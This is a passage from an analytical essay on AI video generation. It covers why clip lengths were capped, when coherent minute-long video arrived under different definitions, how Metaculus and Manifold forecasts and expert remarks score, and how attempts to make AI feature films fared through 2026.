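Companies most readily cite cost as the explanation. *Alex Mashrabov, CEO of Higgsfield, on orchestrating AI video models*, an interview by the investment research firm Sacra, puts the computation for video at around 100 times that for text. When OpenAI launched Sora 2 for free, its only stated plan for making money was to charge for extra videos if demand exceeded the available computing power. Several services also let customers test ideas cheaply. Seedance 2.5, for example, has a mode that makes drafts in 480p and then produces a 1080p version of only the one the customer picks.

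The best evidence that cost limited clip length is that OpenAI twice gave different subscribers different maximum lengths. A model that can make 20 seconds of video for one customer can do so for everyone, so cost must explain the difference. But it doesn't explain the top limit, since someone paying $200 a month might have paid more for a full minute. At Google's November 2026 price, a minute of 720p video would cost $4.20. Even at *Air Head*'s ratio of 300 minutes generated for each minute used, a finished minute would cost $1,260, which is tiny compared with the budget of the $250 million television series Kahn mentioned.

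Google also charges the same price per second for a 3-second clip as for a 15-second one. With full attention, a 60-second generation takes four times as many comparisons as four separate 15-second generations, so a developer might well have to charge more per second for long clips. Published prices don't show whether this is happening.

Quality explains the upper limits better than cost does. In an article about its customer Higgsfield, OpenAI acknowledges that with earlier models "characters drifted, products changed shape, and longer sequences broke down". The limits on clip extension also suggest a quality problem. A company that charges by the second earns more from every extension, and each extension costs it about the same to produce. If cost were the only obstacle, Google would have had no reason to stop at 148 seconds with Veo 3.1 or at 40 seconds with Omni 1.1. A likely reason is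 that the results became too poor to sell, although companies sometimes set limits just to keep a product simple.

Cost and quality also reinforce each other, because customers pay for failed attempts. Suppose that a minute-long generation were available at $0.07 a second, and that the video has the same chance of holding together in every five-second stretch. The user discards any generation with a fault and tries again. The expected cost of a good minute is then the price of the footage divided by the chance that a whole generation succeeds:

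| Chance that five seconds hold | One 60-second generation | Four 15-second generations |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $14.87 | $5.76 |
| 95% | $7.77 | $4.90 |
| 99% | $4.74 | $4.33 |

Short clips are much cheaper when faults are common, because each fault spoils less footage, but this advantage almost disappears when faults are rare. The table leaves out the work of making four clips match, so at 99% many users would probably prefer the single generation. This suggests that clips should get longer as models become more reliable, and the limits did rise from 10 or 15 seconds to 30 in 2026.

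Short clips can also suit what customers do with them. Gary Lipkowitz, who runs the business-video company Vyond, told MIT Technology Review in 2024 that using a generative model was like rolling dice, and that most production teams could not accept that. Shorter clips give an editor more chances to reject a bad result. The magazine also pointed out that most scene-setting shots in feature films last only a few seconds, though they can take hours to film. Some of the largest markets want short videos. Observer's *The Creator of Snapchat’s Viral Face Filters Is Redefining How Short-Form Videos* (2026) reports that Higgsfield's clips typically lasted three to ten seconds and were meant for TikTok, Instagram and YouTube Shorts. Mashrabov argued that anyone who wants to become popular there needs to post several videos a day. Google considers 15 seconds enough for a complete advertisement.

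Companies have an interest in saying that their limits are what customers want. But customers evidently wanted longer clips, since ByteDance, Alibaba and Kuaishou all moved to 30 seconds within about three months. Higgsfield's weekly film contest, which began on 21 October 2026, is a small example of the demand. Entries must last exactly 120 seconds, and the theme of the first round was a story told in one continuous camera move. With the models on Higgsfield's list, entrants had to join at least four generations and hide the joins.

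## Dating the milestone, scoring the forecasts and explaining the errors

Coherent minute-long video arrived with Phenaki in October 2022 under the lenient definition and with Sora on 15 February 2024 under the middle one. Nobody had shown it under the strict definition by the end of November 2026. Whether some forecasts were right depends on the definition. Park's remark that photorealistic video was "not even close" was wrong by the middle definition but is right so far by the strict one. The Metaculus crowd expected two-minute video too early, unless we count footage that its own makers considered unrealistic. Loose wording explains much of the disagreement about who was right, and there is little evidence that forecasters shared one mistake about the technology.

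### A date for each definition

The Phenaki paper circulated anonymously on 29 September 2022, and Google's researchers published it in October. The forecasts score the same with either date. A 90-minute generated video of a car journey had appeared that May, but it apparently wasn't made from a written prompt, which the lenient definition requires.

The middle date depends on whether the Tokyo walk counts as realistic. Scientific American reported that Siwei Lyu and his colleagues tried existing detection programs on Sora's videos and found that the programs did only slightly better than chance. That is one reason to accept the walk, but programs and people detect different things, so the result can't replace the judgment of a panel of viewers. If a panel rejected the walk, the next candidates would be Google's Veo in May 2024 and Kuaishou's Kling in June, though an announced length counts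 only if the developer also showed a clip that long.

No system has a good claim to meeting the strict definition. MAGI-2, from the Chinese company Sand.ai, launched on 24 November 2026 and makes at most 30 seconds of video in one pass. Faisal (2026), in *Sand.ai's MAGI-2 Makes 30 Seconds of 1080p Video With Sound*, reports that MAGI-2 tied for first place on a leaderboard for animating still images within a day of its launch. Kobsik (2026), in *ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 generates 30-second video clips with built-in audio*, reports that users can extend Seedance 2.5 clips several times. Each extension is presumably a new request, though, and the strict definition allows only one.

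Open research models can make a minute of video from one request, but those in the ID-Forcing comparison produce only 480 × 832 pixels, below the required 1280 × 720, and their video looks worse than that of the commercial services. There also seems to be no published test of any system on 100 varied prompts at this standard, so "not yet shown" means that some system might pass if tested.

That would be surprising. If a minute consists of twelve five-second segments that succeed or fail independently, each must succeed about 94% of the time for half of all minute-long videos to succeed, because 0.944¹² is about 0.5. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), who developed a successor to the VBench benchmark, found that recent models did increasingly well on measures such as temporal consistency but still struggled to follow real-world principles. Models have since improved, but more recent evidence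 showed trouble with short clips.

Manifold's *Will AI generate realistic video of animal movement before 2026?* required five seconds of an animal doing something more than walking, and allowed hand-picked clips. Around the start of 2026, traders submitted clips from Veo 3.1 and Sora 2, and the market's creator accepted none of them. In one, a mountain goat moved like a rag doll when a snow leopard jumped on it. In another, a Dalmatian's legs passed through solid objects. The market resolved NO on 30 January.

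One person judged the clips, and several failed partly because the movement was too brief, so the test did not measure realism alone. A jumping goat is also harder to generate than a woman walking. But 100 varied prompts would include some difficult movements, and a system would have to sustain them for a minute.

### Scoring the two-minute question

If Sora's preview counts as the event in the Metaculus question, it came 382 days after the crowd's median forecast and 46 days after its upper quartile, so the crowd was too early. The true error is larger, because the question required two minutes of video and Sora's longest clips lasted one minute.

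The quantile loss, also called the pinball loss, can score all three published dates. Let *q* be the forecast date, *y* the actual date and τ the probability the crowd gave to the event happening by *q*. The loss in days is:

- τ × (*y* − *q*) if the event comes after *q*
- (1 − τ) × (*q* − *y*) if the event comes before *q*

A lower loss is better. The two weights differ because the event should usually come after the lower quartile. The crowd gave the event only a 25% chance of happening by 18 June 2022, so each day of delay after that date adds a quarter of a point to the loss, while each day before it would have added three-quarters.

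These weights reward honest forecasts. If a forecaster moves an honest lower quartile one day later, there is a 75% chance that the penalty falls by 0.25 and a 25% chance that it rises by 0.75, so the expected gain and loss cancel out. Moving the date further makes the expected score worse.

For Sora's preview, the calculation is:

| Forecast | Date | Days before the preview | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
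| Lower quartile | 18 June 2022 | 607 | 0.25 | 151.75 |
| Median | 29 January 2023 | 382 | 0.5 | 191 |
| Upper quartile | 31 December 2023 | 46 | 0.75 | 34.5 |

The average loss is about 126 days. The median contributes most of it, while the upper quartile was nearly right and costs little.

The crowd's loss of 126 days for Sora's preview was much smaller than that of an uninformed forecast. Such a forecast would spread the probability evenly from the question's closing date, 31 December 2021, to the end of August 2031, the upper limit of the question's range. Its quartiles would be at about June 2024, the end of October 2026 and the end of March 2029, and its average loss would be 347 days.

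The result changes when a different event counts:

| Event that counts | Date used | Crowd's loss in days | Even spread's loss in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated car journey, no prompt | 27 May 2022 | 95 | 662 |
| Phenaki's story | 31 October 2022 | 62 | 583 |
| Sora's preview, one minute long | 15 February 2024 | 126 | 347 |
| *Self-Forcing++*, over four minutes long | 31 October 2025 | 438 | 208 |
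| Nothing by 30 November 2026 | Later than that | At least 635 | At least 152 |

For the papers from October 2022 and October 2025, the table uses the last day of the month. If the car journey counts as the milestone, the crowd's forecast was too late, since even its lower quartile came 22 days after the event. If Phenaki's story counts, the forecast was good, because the event fell within the middle half of the crowd's probability and the median was only 90 days late. The crowd scores better than the even spread only if the event came before about 20 November 2024.

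None of the listed events fits the question's title well. The car journey looked like an old, low-resolution upload, Phenaki's developers admitted that its videos could not pass for real, and Sora's clips were too short. The videos from *Self-Forcing++* were long enough but of modest quality. Kuaishou announced a two-minute limit for Kling in June 2024. With that date, the crowd's forecast would score better than the even spread if the company had also shown a realistic clip of that length. Higgsfield's ten-minute videos, which IT之家 reported in October 2026, count only if joined clips are allowed.

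The crowd's forecast was probably more than a year too early. Whether it was better than an uninformed forecaster's is uncertain, because that depends on whether a realistic two-minute video appeared before late November 2024.

### Scoring the statements in words

Scientific American published Park's view on 25 July 2023, 205 days before Sora's preview and 503 days before its first public release. If "not even close" meant not within a year, the preview contradicted it, though a forecast that the public wouldn't have the technology within a year would have been right. If it meant not within two years, both events contradicted it. If it meant that the public wouldn't have reliable, minute-long video within five years, it fails only if a system meets the strict definition by July 2028.

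That last reading is generous to Park, who was talking about a complete photorealistic scene and did not say it had to last a minute. By late 2026, ordinary customers could generate 30 seconds of high-definition video, which is long enough for a scene. His remark holds only if the standard includes a length or a level of reliability that he didn't mention.

The table compares the main statements under all three definitions. For the Metaculus question, "a minute" in each definition becomes "two minutes":

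| Statement | Lenient | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus crowd's median, January 2023 | About three months too late | Too early by at least 382 days | Too early by 46 months so far |
| Park, July 2023: "not even close" | Not a fair test, because realism isn't required | Wrong | Right so far |
| Clark, October 2022: clips will get longer | Right about direction | Right about direction | Right about direction |
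| LeCun, January 2024: breakthroughs in one to ten years | Too vague to score | Too vague to score | Too vague to score |
| Miao, March 2024: "some way off" from a single prompt | Not a fair test, because many prompts are allowed | Wrong, because Sora had already done it | Right so far |

The Metaculus crowd's error in the middle column is a minimum, because any realistic two-minute video that met the middle definition would also meet it for one minute, and no system is known to have done that before Sora.

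The verdicts on Clark and LeCun are the same under every definition of the milestone. So is the verdict on the RAND crowd, which was right to give a 1% chance of an AI-generated film or episode on a major streaming service, because that forecast concerned a commercial release. The verdicts on precise forecasts about the technology itself depended most on the definition, so comparing "right" and "wrong" forecasters can favour people who were less precise.

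### Testing the explanations for the errors

Five explanations could account for the errors. Each predicts something different about what forecasters would have said or done:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Forecasters saw only public clips, while laboratories had more compute and data | People inside the laboratories expected long video sooner than outsiders |
| Forecasters mistook limits of cost for limits of principle | They cited memory or computing costs and concluded that the method could not work |
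| Forecasters extended recent progress in a straight line | They cited the slow growth in clip length and gave dates to match |
| Questions had loose wording | One forecast was right on one reading and wrong on another |
| People took a selected preview for routine ability | Confidence jumped after the preview and later proved too high |

Forecasters may have erred because they could not see the compute and data available to Sora's developers. This can't be tested directly, because no public forecast by those developers from before the preview is known, but the indirect evidence is fairly good. Park attributed Sora's quality to larger data and models, and an academic in 2023 could not have run the same experiment. Even in 2025, Elmoghany and colleagues found that clips in open datasets typically lasted only a few seconds and seldom came with details such as shot type or camera motion. OpenAI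 reportedly trained Sora on videos up to a minute long.

Some public clips from July 2023 were more encouraging. On 26 July, the day after Scientific American quoted Park, the software developer Nicholas Neubert posted a 48-second science-fiction trailer that The Conversation said "looks terrific". He made the pictures with the image generator Midjourney and animated them with Runway's Gen-2. Each clip lasted about four seconds, so he needed at least a dozen. A viewer could reasonably have taken the trailer as a sign of fast progress, or concluded from the cuts that longer shots were not yet possible.

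Lack of access also can't explain the Metaculus crowd's error. Those forecasters had seen none of the 2022 text-to-video systems, public or private, but they expected long video too soon. So the explanation fits Park's mistake but not forecasting mistakes in general.

**Cost and principle.** There is hardly any evidence for this explanation. Researchers who complained about cost generally went on to reduce it. *Self-Forcing++* calls the computing costs of diffusion transformers "prohibitively high", especially for long video, and then presents a way to avoid them. *Video Generation Models Explosion 2024* (2025) describes how researchers switched to compressed video because training on high-resolution pixels was expensive.

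Neither of the two best-known sceptics, Park and LeCun, based their argument on the amount of computation required. Park said a leap in intelligence was needed. LeCun objected in principle, because a video has so many possible futures. Someone less prominent may have confused a limit on computation with a limit in principle, but the known statements don't include an example.

Forecasters who expected cost to limit public access have a better case. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, says Sora closed because it consumed too much compute, a reason OpenAI's closure notice left out. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* similarly describes the closure as part of a cull of "server-intensive" side projects. Rivals kept their services running, so the cost wasn't prohibitive for everyone. But a forecaster who thought in 2023 that long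 video would be technically possible but too expensive to offer widely would have been closer to the truth than one who expected quick abundance or a permanent barrier.

**Straight-line extrapolation** would have been an easy error to make. ModelScope produced two-second clips in March 2023 and Google's Lumiere produced five-second clips in January 2024, a gain of three seconds in ten months. At that rate, reaching a minute would take another 183 months, until April 2039. Constant percentage growth gives a much earlier date. Clip length had grown by a factor of 2.5 in ten months, so growing by another factor of 12 would take about 27 months, until April 2026. That is still more than two years after Sora's preview, which came a few weeks after Lumiere.

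The result also depends on the starting point. A line drawn from Imagen Video through Lumiere would never reach a minute, because Google's clips got slightly shorter between the two models.

No known forecaster made this calculation, so the explanation is plausible but undocumented. The forecasters who gave reasons for optimism looked at other trends. Clark considered the size of networks and datasets, while *Synthetic Media and The Future of Film* considered the speed of progress in images. Both forecasts did reasonably well, although neither was precise. An earlier warning that expectations were lagging behind progress came in October 2022, when Inverse's *Deepfakes could get super advanced (and weird) thanks to these breakthroughs* quoted the computer scientist David Bau, who called the big commercial advances "quite stunning, even for experts".

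**Loose wording.** The evidence for this explanation is strong, and a later Metaculus question is an unusually clear example. In October 2024, *When will OpenAI publicly release Sora, its text-to-video model?* (2024) had a median forecast of 9 February 2025 and a lower quartile of 22 December 2024. OpenAI opened Sora to ChatGPT subscribers in some countries on 9 December 2024. If that counts as a public release, the median was 62 days too late and the lower quartile 13 days too late.

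But the question was still open in August 2025, when Metaculus gave the estimate as later than 30 December 2025. Forecasters had presumably decided that a release to subscribers in some countries did not meet the criteria. By that reading, the median forecast date, in February 2025, was at least 324 days too early. Whether the forecast was too late or too early therefore depends on the meaning of "publicly release", although the facts of OpenAI's release were known.

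The two-minute question has the same problem, since its loss ranges from 62 days to more than 635 depending on what counts. Loose wording can also cause a real error if forecasters predict an easier event than the question's writer intended, but the published figures don't show whether any Metaculus forecasters did this.

**Selected previews.** Selected previews can't explain errors in forecasts made before February 2024, but they may explain some of the overconfidence afterwards. After the Sora preview, Manifold traders put the chance of realistic animal video before 2025 at 93%, even though the market's creator told them that no Sora clip qualified and that their own estimate was lower. The price later fell to 48%, and the market resolved NO.

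The Brier score measures the error in the 93% forecast. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. A 93% forecast scores 0.93² = 0.86 when the answer is no, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25.

The market accepted selected examples, so confusing Sora's best clips with its typical ones does not fully explain the traders' error. They seem to have mistaken impressive clips for ones that met the written conditions, or expected much faster improvement in the following months. The market's creator thought the best example was a Dalmatian, but it was only walking, and the golden retriever puppies had too much snow over them to judge their movement.

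People who confused the preview with a product had less excuse, because the Sora team was open about the difference. The Decoder's *OpenAI's video AI Sora will not be released "anytime soon"* describes an interview in which Tim Brooks of OpenAI said the company had no timeline for turning Sora into a product. It was still collecting feedback, and the model had trouble with hands and complicated movements.

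These findings suggest that the mistakes had different causes. Limited access to compute and data best explains Park's surprise. Loose wording explains why nobody can settle the Metaculus question, and impressive samples probably contributed to the 93%. Neither general overcaution nor general overexcitement among forecasters would explain all three cases.

### How many forecasters were right

The known record before the preview consists of fourteen statements: the eleven forecasts with a date or horizon, and the remarks by Park, LeCun and Clark. Only four of them can be tested against Sora's arrival. The Metaculus crowd was too early, Park was too late, and Clark and *Synthetic Media and The Future of Film* were right. The two correct forecasts were easier to get right because Clark gave no date and the essay's range ran from "several years" to a decade.

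Of the other ten forecasts, some have deadlines as late as 2028, some concern events that Sora can't settle, and some are too vague to score. For example, Alexander's 40% forecast for a short cartoon is still open. Moore's view that a Pixar-standard short from one prompt was far away has no date, but Sora's preview did not contradict it.

Two errors and two successes don't show whether forecasters generally did well or badly. Even if Park, LeCun and Clark were a random sample of the field, one clear case of excessive pessimism among three people would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91% for the share of forecasters who were too pessimistic.

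These forecasts are not a random sample, because Sora drew attention to the pessimists' remarks. Someone who started from the reactions to Sora would find Park's and LeCun's forecasts but probably miss Clark's.

One way to check for this bias is to look at what else the same outlets published at the time. In July 2023, the month of Park's forecast, Scientific American also published a podcast about the actors' strike, *Here's Why Actors Are So Worried about AI*. Bushwick and Bose interviewed Hany Farid, who thought that a performer inserted into a video from a single photograph would be too glitchy for Hollywood. But he also imagined asking ChatGPT for a script and generating the voices and video on a laptop, "if this technology really gets good", and wondered whether the studios should then fear for their own jobs.

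Farid gave no date, so his answer doesn't count as a correct forecast. But it does show that a reporter at the same magazine could find a more open-minded expert in the same month. A few months earlier, Dazed had called the AI video revolution "increasingly imminent" after comparing the Will Smith video with clips made a month later. That was a journalist's impression, not a specialist's forecast, but it is also evidence that not everyone in 2023 thought good AI video was far away.

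Hindsight can affect the choice of milestone as well as the choice of forecasters. Someone writing a definition in 2022 might have banned cuts, which would exclude the Tokyo walk and move the date past 15 February 2024 unless another of Sora's minute-long clips qualified. The Metaculus title is less vulnerable to hindsight because its writer set the length at two minutes and the resolution at 256 × 256 pixels in 2019, before anyone knew which system would come close. Sora's preview did not meet that standard.

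The bias can also favour the sceptics. Someone determined to defend them could keep adding conditions, such as public access, continuous shots and correct physics, until no system passes. The strict definition includes several of these, and it would be unfair to count Park's 2023 remark as a success because of requirements he never mentioned. The middle definition is the fairer test of his statement, and he accepted the result himself.

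## How forecasts changed after Sora

When OpenAI previewed Sora, traders in Alexander's Manifold market raised their estimate of the chance of a "pretty good" full-length AI film by early 2028 from about 30% to about 40%. In June 2026 the estimate was 32%. By then people had chained AI models together to make feature-length films, but the films were poor. On Metaculus, the forecast date for a critically acclaimed AI film slipped from 2030 to 2031.

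### From 30% to 40% and most of the way back

Alexander reported the jump from 30% to 40% four days after the preview. The odds rose from 0.43 (0.3/0.7) to 0.67 (0.4/0.6), a factor of about 1.56. By Bayes' rule, traders thought the preview was about 1.56 times as likely if the film would arrive in time as if it would not. This was a moderate update, which would take someone from 50% to 61%, or from Alexander's own 2% to 3%. Both prices are approximate, so the factor could be different. A move from 32% to 38% would give 1.3, and one from 28% to 42% would give 1.9.

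A market with a fixed deadline should also fall when nothing happens, because less time remains. The last column of the table shows what the price would have been if traders had started at 40%, thought the film equally likely to arrive in any month, and learned nothing later except that it hadn't arrived:

| Date | Price | Odds, to 1 | Price if only time had passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the preview | 30% | 0.43 | – |
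| Just after the preview | 40% | 0.67 | 40% |
| September 2024 | 40% | 0.67 | 35% |
| May 2025 | 38% | 0.61 | 29% |
| April 2026 | 26% | 0.35 | 20% |
| June 2026 | 32% | 0.47 | 18% |

Between May 2025 and April 2026, the odds fell by a factor of about 1.7, slightly more than they had risen after the preview. Under this assumption, time alone would have lowered them by a factor of about 1.6. But most people who expected such a film probably expected it close to the deadline. If so, a year without one should have lowered the odds less, and more of the fall reflects pessimism.

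Early in 2025, after the public had tried Sora, Manifold traders argued about whether a price near 40% made sense. One called it ridiculous because Sora had no object permanence (it lost track of hidden things) and nobody had proposed a way to fix this. Another suggested training much larger models, or training on long, continuous recordings of video games, as the makers of GameNGen had. The first trader replied that a barrel vanishes in the first five seconds of GameNGen's own demonstration.

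The trader who favoured larger models assumed that training runs double in size every five or six months, and expected a model in 2028 to be 1,000 times more powerful than Sora. At that rate, training runs would grow by a factor of roughly 200 to 600 between Sora's preview and the start of 2028. Even if that growth continued, nobody knew how much training a model would need to keep a cast of characters consistent for two hours.

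Another trader thought that only computing power was missing, and estimated that existing machines could already make 24 minutes of video a day. But at that rate the footage for a 90-minute film would take less than four days, so a shortage of machines to run the model can't have been the main obstacle.

Google's Veo 3, released in May 2025, impressed many Manifold traders but hardly moved the price. One trader took this as a sign that the market was well calibrated, and another replied that a flat price was too little evidence. A third thought a YES would most likely come from a language model that used a 30-second video model as a tool and prompted it many times. By late 2026, 30-second video models were being sold, and people were already making films in roughly this way with shorter clips.

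The news in March 2026 that OpenAI would close Sora gave Manifold traders a reason to sell. One admitted being "a little hasty" in betting the price down so far. Others thought OpenAI was cutting a product that cost too much to run, and one had seen no sign that the company was ending its video research. If that trader was right, the closure was better evidence about OpenAI's business than about the technology.

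An AI trading account called Terminator2 made the most detailed argument for NO that spring, putting the chance of YES at 12% to 15%. It argued that longer clips would not supply a coherent story over 7,200 seconds, characters whose behaviour develops, directing, or acting. A human trader found it funny that an AI denied scaling was enough, reasoning that people who trusted in scaling should also trust the AI's opinion.

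The price then recovered to 32%, with 4,463 traders, according to Accrue's *Markets by Scott Alexander*. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, was more doubtful in mid-2026, calling a YES "highly improbable". But it was answering a version of the Manifold question that set a minimum of 90 minutes and spelled out requirements for plot, characters and sound that Alexander had left to his own judgement.

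### A film in a hundred one-minute blocks

In the post that reported the jump, Alexander also described a plan for a film of a hundred one-minute blocks, with GPT-4 writing the outline and Sora generating the video. He expected problems with sound and consistency, but thought the plan needed "incremental improvement rather than a grand breakthrough".

A reader of Astral Codex Ten who held one of the larger NO positions in the market disagreed. The reader thought Sora's images were very good but its consistency was "really bad". People sank into the ground, clothes and hair changed even in scenes with one person, and some figures were absurdly large or small compared with others. The reader expected these flaws to be "magnified x1000" in a film with several characters whom viewers needed to tell apart.

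The factor of 1,000 is rhetorical, but a rough count supports the idea behind it. The woman in Sora's Tokyo clip has to look the same in two shots. A film with six main characters who each appear in 30 scenes has 180 appearances. Suppose each appearance has a 99% chance of matching the character's established look. The chance that all 180 match is 0.99¹⁸⁰, or about 16%. The model also has to keep the characters distinct, and six characters form 15 pairs that it could confuse.

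Another reader thought a separate model could fix the hair and clothes by making one picture consistent with another, but worried more about places. In Sora's clip of a gold-rush town, the camera flies past a building, then turns to show no building there. Correcting single pictures would not fix that, so the reader suggested generating whole scenes as 3D models. The reader also expected that AI would still be unable to write a genuinely good script in 2030.

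In July 2026 a hobbyist tested something very close to Alexander's plan. *Can an LLM make a feature length movie on its own* describes how the hobbyist used twelve AI models from five companies to adapt William Hope Hodgson's novel *The House on the Borderland*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote the storyboard and coordinated the others, which generated pictures, video, narration and music. The film lasts about 1 hour 48 minutes.

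The hobbyist calls the result a failure, even with human help. The storyboard at first ran 49 minutes, although the instructions asked for a feature film, and scenes often had too much or too little action for their length. The video models struggled with faces, confused left and right, and gave lines to the wrong character. After watching a cut, the hobbyist typically sent back about 400 lines of corrections, and Claude fixed the largest groups of problems but lost track of the rest. One viewer found most scenes physically plausible but the continuity between cuts "almost nonexistent". Another noticed that characters who were supposed to be admiring a waterfall were looking away from it.

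The film contains 849 clips averaging 7.6 seconds, so Alexander's blocks were far too long. Even the models sold later in 2026, which generate 30-second clips, would need 200 generations to fill his 100 minutes, and a face or a room can change at each join.

In early 2025, a Manifold trader suggested that a video model might need to succeed only one time in 50, because another AI would find the good clips and the cost of generating the rest would be the only limit. The hobbyist had a better success rate, with about one clip in seven making the final cut, but the film still failed. Selection can remove a clip with a bad face, but it can't ensure that two acceptable clips show the same room. Shots that failed once were also much more likely to fail again, so the difficult scenes took many attempts and didn't improve much.

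More human work produced better films, though still not good ones. dawndrain (2026) started from a story and had Claude write the script, then made reference pictures, a storyboard and clips. A version worth showing took about fifteen rounds of revision. According to the FutureSearch answer to the Manifold question, the makers of *Hell Grind* (95 minutes) and *Dreams of Violets* (75 minutes) generated thousands of clips by hand and edited heavily. The answer cites reviews that complained of nonsensical plots, awkward dialogue and accents that changed.

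Alexander correctly predicted that people would build such films by dividing a story into small parts. Sound arrived with Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 in 2025, and ordinary improvements were enough for his approach to produce a film of the right length. But the trader betting against him correctly predicted what would go wrong, and improvements up to mid-2026 had not fixed it. The July film would also fail the market's single-prompt condition, because a person watched it and sent corrections.

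### What people expected of Sora by the end of 2025

Alexander also published Manifold forecasts about Sora for the end of 2025, and singled out one that gave a 54% chance that people would have bypassed Sora's safety rules and used it to make pornography.

A related market, listed beside Manifold's *How many parameters does the OpenAI*, gave a 10% chance that someone would get explicitly pornographic videos from Sora within three months of its release. The two figures are closer than they look. If the chance stayed the same each month, 10% in three months would be about 36% over the nearly 13 months from Sora's release to the end of 2025.

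It is hard to find out how Manifold resolved the question behind the 54% forecast, and events in the Sora app don't clearly settle it. Willison (2025), in *Sora might have a 'pervert' problem on its hands*, linked to Katie Notopoulos's description of what happened after she let anyone put her likeness in a video. A stranger made one in which she appeared pregnant, and the stranger's profile contained only similar videos of women. Notopoulos recognised it as fetish content. But the stranger didn't need a jailbreak, and people could disagree about whether such a clip is pornography. The answer makes little difference to the forecast's Brier score, which is 0.21 if the answer is yes and 0.29 if it is no.

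Mowshowitz made a stronger prediction in the week after the preview. He didn't think Sora and similar systems would be anywhere near ready by 2025 to create content that "anyone sane" would want to watch. He was even more doubtful about video made directly from prompts than about AI changes to existing work. One of his readers disagreed and predicted that in two years, a team of five to ten people could make the equivalent of a $500 million Marvel film in six months for under $1 million.

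If "by 2025" means the start of that year, Mowshowitz was mostly right. OpenAI had released Sora only three weeks earlier, and the best-known films made with it had needed a lot of human editing. If it includes all of 2025, the Sora app is evidence against his forecast. Stratechery's *User-Prompted Video* described the app as "going viral" that autumn, and the app's videos were short clips that users made from prompts, the kind he had doubted most. A great many people watched them, though some of the interest was probably in the novelty, and Stratechery was unsure how compelling the app would be in the long run.

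Mowshowitz may have been thinking of longer work, since he compared AI video with Netflix and the television series *Severance*. His prediction held for that kind of content throughout 2025 and into 2026. His reader's prediction failed, because the AI films of mid-2026 were far below the standard of a Marvel film.

Mowshowitz also saw that getting a good clip would cost more than generating a single clip. He considered 50 cents a minute cheap for some purposes but expensive for people who had to make many attempts. The hobbyist who made the July 2026 film estimated the cost of its footage at a much higher price, 10 cents a second. At that price, the 6,454 seconds in the final cut would cost $645, and the rejected clips would raise the total to $5,146, or about $48 for each finished minute.

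### Metaculus on feature films

In March 2025, Metaculus' median forecast for a critically acclaimed film made wholly by AI was July 2030. Alexander had also cited 2030 just after the preview. By November 2025, the median was April 2031, with the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and December 2036, according to the side panel of Metaculus' *When will the New York Times publish an article that it claims* (2024).

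The median date moved nine months later over about eight months, so the expected wait stayed at a little over five years. Forecasters seem to have seen little in 2025 that brought such a film closer, even though Veo 3 and Sora 2 both came out that year. But the median may also have reflected old forecasts, since only three people had joined the 100 who had already made one. In March 2025, Metaculus still showed a 4.4% probability for dates before 2024. No film had satisfied the question by then, so some forecasters had probably not updated their answers.

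Metaculus and Manifold roughly agreed about the near future. In November 2025, the Metaculus crowd's lower quartile was March 2028, which implies a 25% chance by then. In April 2026, the Manifold price for early 2028 was 26%. The criteria differ, so some of the agreement may be coincidence.

Metaculus' *When will an original, wholly AI-generated feature film rank #1* (2022) is about when such a film will be the most popular title on a major streaming service. In October 2025, the median forecast was June 2029, almost two years before the median for critical acclaim. That order makes sense if curiosity can attract an audience before AI films are good enough to win over critics. However, the upper quartile was July 2038, later than for critical acclaim, so forecasters were less certain about popularity. The two questions also had different forecasters.

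### From a consistent minute to a full film

Before Sora, a forecast about long AI video could mean a minute or two in which a person's face stayed the same. Afterwards, people talked about much longer work. Tianwei Yin, who helped develop the CausVid video software, told Scientific American that he believed systems would reach five minutes by the following year and could reach an hour soon after. The magazine also reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had described high-school students making feature-length AI films in the coming years. Yin was forecasting the length of videos, while Pichai was forecasting what people would make with AI tools. Either forecast could be right even if no system could generate a film from a single prompt.

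In their survey, Elmoghany and colleagues divide the problems of making longer videos into separate tasks, including keeping one person's identity consistent, combining several people in a coherent scene, and planning a sequence of shots. Sora's best clips were strong evidence of progress on the first. They provided less evidence about the other two and none about writing a plot.

An early success brings a good film closer only to the extent that the remaining work had to wait for that success. Suppose a forecaster in 2023 expected a consistent minute of video in 2026 and a good film in 2030, and Sora then produces the minute in 2024. If the remaining four years of work could begin only once the minute existed, the forecaster should now expect the film in 2028. But if the slowest part is scriptwriting, which was going to take until 2030 regardless, the date doesn't change. The right adjustment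 is probably between zero and two years, because people could work on AI scripts without waiting for Sora but needed decent AI clips before they could learn to direct and edit them.

By the same reasoning, a trader could have been very impressed by Sora and still have moved only from 30% to 40%. Suppose that before the preview the trader gave a 50% chance that the pictures would be good enough by 2028, and a 60% chance that the other requirements would be met, including the story, the acting and Alexander's approval. If the two are independent, the chance of the film is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. To reach 40%, the trader has to raise the chance for the pictures from 50% to 67%, doubling the odds. Even if the trader became certain about the pictures, the chance of the film would rise only to 60%.

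For two Manifold traders, the forecast depended less on how long a face stayed the same than on how many mistakes an audience would forgive. One gave a 70% chance that AI would be able to make some sort of full-length film or television episode in 2028, but expected it to be unimpressive. The other pointed out that real films contain many continuity errors, so audiences might tolerate more of them in an AI film than sceptics assumed.

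Progress on clips can also slow before the rest of the work is finished. At the start of the year, the hobbyist who made the July 2026 film had expected faster improvement, and later blamed the shortfall on leading AI companies no longer competing to have the best video generator. Companies were still putting money into the field, including about $75 million in a partnership between Google and the film company A24. But FutureSearch, in its answer to the Manifold question, argued that companies had more to gain from tools for film-makers than from a system that makes a whole film by itself.

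The hobbyist remained optimistic. *Can an LLM make a feature length movie on its own* predicts that the problems with the July film will all be fixed by the end of 2027, just in time for the deadline of Alexander's market. In a reply to a reader, its writer allowed two years for AI films to stop being obviously silly, which would miss that deadline by a few months.
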